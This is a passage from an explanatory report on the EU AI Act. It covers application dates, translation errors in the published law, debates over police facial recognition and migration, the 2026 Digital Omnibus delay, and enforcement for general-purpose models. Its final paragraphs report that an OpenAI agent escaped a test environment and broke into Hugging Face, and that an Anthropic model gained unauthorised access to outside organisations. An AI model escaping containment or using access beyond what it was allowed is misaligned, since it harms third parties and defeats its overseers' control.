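| 2 August 2027 | The rules for high-risk AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices |

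Only the obligations in the last row were to apply after 36 months. For the uses that dominated the public debate, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses whether someone can repay a loan, the law allowed 24 months. Parliament's press release of 13 March had given 36 months for "obligations for high-risk systems" without making this distinction, so a company that relied on it for such software would have expected an extra year to comply.

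Article 111 treats older systems more generously. The high-risk rules cover a system on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and policing have until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in use before August 2027.

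In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to moving the dates for high-risk systems from 2026 and 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*.

### Corrections to the published law

The lawyer-linguists' check missed some mistakes. Between September 2025 and March 2026 the Council circulated three more sets of draft corrections, this time to the published law. Member states had between three and eight days to comment, because the Council's lawyers classed the mistakes as obvious errors. The negotiators had worked in English, and none of the three sets concerns the English version.

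The largest set is the Council of the EU's *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2025) of 17 September 2025. It covers nine languages: Spanish, German, French, Irish, Lithuanian, Hungarian, Slovak, Slovenian and Swedish. Some corrections are trivial. The French one removes a stray plural, and the Spanish ones mainly replace the word for "deepfake". The Hungarian corrections replace the term for "serious incident" in a dozen places, including the whole article on reporting such incidents.

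Several other mistakes reversed or distorted the meaning:

- The German definition of a biometric categorisation system had lost the word "not". The Act excludes systems that are a necessary side feature of another commercial service, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face. In German, the definition covered only those systems.
- Another German error affected the transitional rule for older high-risk systems. It used the word for "deployers", the organisations that use a system, where the law means all "operators", including the companies that build and sell it.
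- The Swedish definition of a provider included someone who "has" an AI system, instead of someone who has one developed. The translator had apparently misread the English.
- The Slovak and Swedish versions of the threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models seem to have lost the raised exponent in 10^25. Read literally, they set the limit at 1,025 operations, which any model would exceed in a tiny fraction of a second.

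A second set of corrections, for the Dutch and Slovenian versions, followed on 12 December 2025, also under the title *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2025). The Dutch version of recital 19, which explains what counts as a publicly accessible space, was also missing a "not", so it stated that online spaces are covered because they are not physical spaces. The Slovenian corrections mostly concern technical terms for general-purpose models, such as "benchmarks" and "architecture".

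The third set, the Council of the EU's *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2026), dates from 16 March 2026 and concerns only the Czech text. Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs their systems generate automatically, but the Czech text had placed this duty on users.

Such mistakes do not change the law across the EU. The Court of Justice gives no language version priority over the others, and it interprets a faulty passage using the other versions and the law's purpose. But a Czech hospital or a German software company will normally read the Act in its own language. By the time the Council circulated the German correction, the definition with the missing "not" had been in the Official Journal for fourteen months, and the bans that depend on it had applied for seven months.

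## The objections to the text and what happened to them

### Facial recognition by police

According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, opponents who spoke on 12 March 2024 mainly attacked the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of The Left, said the text permitted biometric tracking of citizens. She blamed the Commission President for wanting to be first at any price, and said it would be better to come second than to tell the world that snooping on people is acceptable. Her German colleague Cornelia Ernst said a long list of exceptions had hollowed out Parliament's ban, and Sandra Pereira of Portugal made a similar complaint. Clara Ponsatí said the exceptions "open the door to hard-core authoritarianism". Patrick Breyer described the result as "one wanted, everyone monitored" (translated from German).

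Rights groups also objected to the text. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2024), a statement from the day of the vote, Amnesty adviser Mher Hakobyan said the EU had put the interests of industry and police above human rights. He also criticised the EU for not banning the export of what he called draconian AI technologies.

Article 5 prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly need it for one of three purposes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls these exceptions narrow:

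- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

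A member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and it can choose a stricter law or none. The police then have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* also requires them to weigh the harm they expect if they don't use the system against the consequences of using it for everyone affected. In an emergency they may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based only on the system's match.

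These conditions limit when police may switch the system on and whom they may look for. But to find one suspect in a railway station, the software still has to scan the face of everyone who walks past, so Breyer's slogan was technically accurate. He overstated the case when he said that the Act did not forbid governments any of the technologies he had described, because it forbids live face scanning outside the exceptions. He was right that the Act lets police use the other two, software that reports unusual behaviour to them and software that is supposed to detect lies.

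Under the Act, police may use live identification to confirm the identity of a "targeted" person. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, argues that this vague word could cover people who are not suspects in any investigation.

Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens would also have preferred a complete ban, but he defended the compromise, saying that indiscriminate mass surveillance was no longer possible. He preferred it to an "AI Wild West", comparing the text with having no AI law, while Ernst compared it with the ban Parliament had adopted in June 2023.

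The Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines, which Freshfields has summarised, do not bind the courts. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, distinguishes between selling a system and using it. For live identification by police, the Act bans only the use, so European companies may still make and export such systems, as Amnesty had complained.

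On 18 March 2025, weeks after the Act's ban on police use of live facial recognition took effect, Hungary's parliament passed laws that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and the police to identify participants by facial recognition. *Legal analysis*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, argues that these laws violate the AI Act. Identifying people for attending a banned march is not among the purposes for which the Act permits live identification. It is less clear whether the police identify people live or afterwards. The Act treats identification after only a short delay as live, but it allows later identification from recordings under certain conditions.

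Italy has gone furthest in using the exceptions openly. In June 2026 its cabinet approved a draft decree allowing live facial recognition for purposes such as fighting terrorism and finding missing people. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, promised "no generalised Big Brother", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. On 30 July a Commission spokesperson warned that the Act clearly banned tracking people's daily movements in public, as Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reported, and a committee of the Italian parliament postponed its vote on the draft.

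The committee approved the draft a few days later, after the opposition had walked out. It asked that a "competent magistrate" (translated) authorise live use, according to Cinelli (*IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*, 2026). The cabinet adopted the decree on 4 August with some changes, which Sky TG24 linked to the EU's warning (*Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). Il Sole 24 Ore still found it unclear when police could keep images they had collected without the required authorisation. The Act requires police to delete the data if authorisation is refused.

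*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Italy had begun using live facial recognition by 1 October. The critics were right that governments would use the exceptions. It is too early to know whether this will become the mass surveillance they predicted, which depends largely on how often magistrates refuse permission to use it.

EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out that any member state may instead ban live identification completely, including its use by private companies.

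### Migration and borders

Ernst considered the lack of bans on AI in migration and border control just as bad as the police exceptions. Amnesty also said the Act failed to protect migrants, refugees and asylum seekers equally.

Closing the debate, Tudorache wrongly said that Parliament had added prohibitions on "migration or border management". The Act contains no ban specific to migration. It classifies four uses by migration and border authorities as high-risk: lie detectors and similar tools, assessments of the risk a traveller poses, tools that help decide asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that identify people, except those that check travel documents. The usual high-risk duties, including human oversight and the fundamental rights assessment, apply to all four.

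Even these rules are weaker at the border than elsewhere:

- Authorities register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.
- Two people normally have to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for border control, migration and policing.
- The ban on emotion recognition does not protect an asylum seeker in an interview, which is neither work nor education.
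- The ban on live facial recognition does not extend to border control areas, because the Act does not count them as publicly accessible.

Software that forecasts how many people will try to cross a border, without assessing any individual, is not on the high-risk list at all.

When Parliament and the Council amended Article 5 in 2026, they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material, but they did not add the missing bans on migration. The same law postponed the high-risk rules, including those for asylum and border systems, until December 2027.

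### Burdens on business and the Digital Omnibus

Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn warned in the debate that the Act's unclear wording and bureaucracy would burden smaller companies. Voss said that by protecting everything and everyone, the EU was missing out on some of the value that innovation creates. Supporters replied that the strict rules would not apply to most AI, and that small firms would get help where they did. Susana Solís Pérez of Spain said that 80% of AI uses were low-risk. Rovana Plumb of Romania praised the low-cost priority access that smaller firms would have to the regulatory sandboxes.

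On 22 September 2025, a Commission official told Members that the Commission was not considering a pause (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). On 19 November, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules. They would start only once the Commission had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or at the latest in December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

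The standards translate the Act's general duties into technical specifications. A company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. Without them, it has to work out what counts as, for example, sufficiently accurate data, which is harder for a firm without its own lawyers. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by Parliament's research service, reports that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to name the authorities that would supervise compliance with the rules.

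DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the technology industry's association, argued that companies could not realistically comply under these conditions. It also criticised the Commission for combining the urgent delay with other changes to the Act. Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act as Benifei's adviser, shared this concern and wrote in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission could have proposed the delay separately and had it approved within a few months. She warned that if the whole package was not ready by 2 August 2026, the original rules might apply for a few months and then stop applying. She considered the member states' delays an even bigger cause of the problem than the late standards.

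Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to Parliament's announcement, Members replaced the Commission's flexible start date with fixed dates so that companies could plan. Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* quotes Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP and one of the two rapporteurs, as wanting "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules". The committees also wanted lighter duties for products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and medical devices.

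Negotiators agreed a text with the Council on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June, this time with only 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. As with the AI Act, the Council had promised by letter to accept the agreed text, and Parliament's new position replaced its earlier amendments, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

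The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives most of the new dates. The one for sandboxes comes from Verfassungsblog (2026).

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit, policing and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
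| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one working sandbox in each member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also granted some of Voss's requests. It extends several kinds of relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. All small and medium-sized companies, not just the smallest, may now use a simpler quality management system. The Commission can lift duties that duplicate equally protective product-safety rules. Voss got less than he wanted on personal data, since the law widens access to sensitive data only for finding and correcting bias.

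Kokalari and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, led Parliament's work on the Omnibus. The Act's rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, did not. Tudorache had left Parliament in 2024, so he had no vote on the Omnibus. In the 2024 debate he had said that the Act already balanced protection and innovation. Benifei, who was re-elected, had called in the same debate for common investment, a capital markets union and shared supercomputers to make Europe competitive, but not for lighter rules.

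EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* called the deal "a deregulation file presented as simplification" and urged Parliament and the Council to reject it. It argued that the Commission should have used guidance, resources and enforcement to make the existing law work. By contrast, Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argued that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and found the changes "more cosmetic than real".

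The delay mostly shows that the objection prevailed. Companies had not yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, so nobody could have measured what they cost smaller firms. In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council attribute the heavier burden to late standards and slow work by member states. Both are failures to prepare for the rules and are little evidence of whether the rules are too strict.

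Voss and Hahn's objections to the wording were better supported. Parliament and the Council admitted that the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether some products contain high-risk AI, was not clear enough, and they narrowed it. They also found that the duty to train staff in AI, which had applied since February 2025, had burdened smaller companies in particular. Employers now have to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

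### Testing general-purpose models

Kim van Sparrentak demanded mandatory testing for image generators and all large language models. The Act requires testing only for models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Developers can estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of a model's parameters, its adjustable values, and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, that gives

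6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24,

which is below the threshold. With twice as many parameters, the result is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

Such a threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the number before anyone uses the model. But it measures the computation used in training, and only indirectly how dangerous the model is. The Act therefore lets developers argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate models below it because of their abilities or number of users. Breton argued that the two tiers spared most developers an excessive burden.

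The misuse of image generators soon gave van Sparrentak's objection some support. These systems usually need far less computation than the threshold, yet people use them to make fake nude pictures of real women and children. After a scandal over such pictures made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, Parliament and the Council added the bans on sexual images to the Omnibus. If users can foreseeably and repeatedly get a system to produce such material, its provider must now have reasonable safeguards, whatever the size of the underlying model. The rule covers one serious kind of harm and does not require the general testing she wanted.

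The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published a few weeks earlier, explains how developers can meet them. Benifei and McNamara welcomed it as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

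The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced", although the EU had just postponed most of the high-risk rules.

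He was responding to questions about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, one had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

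Lawyers quoted in the press doubt that the Act covers such incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. But Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from their "development" as well as from their sale and use. The Commission could argue that this includes keeping a model contained while testing it. Van Sparrentak wanted smaller models tested too, but that would not settle this question, because OpenAI and Anthropic must already meet the stricter duties for their most powerful models.
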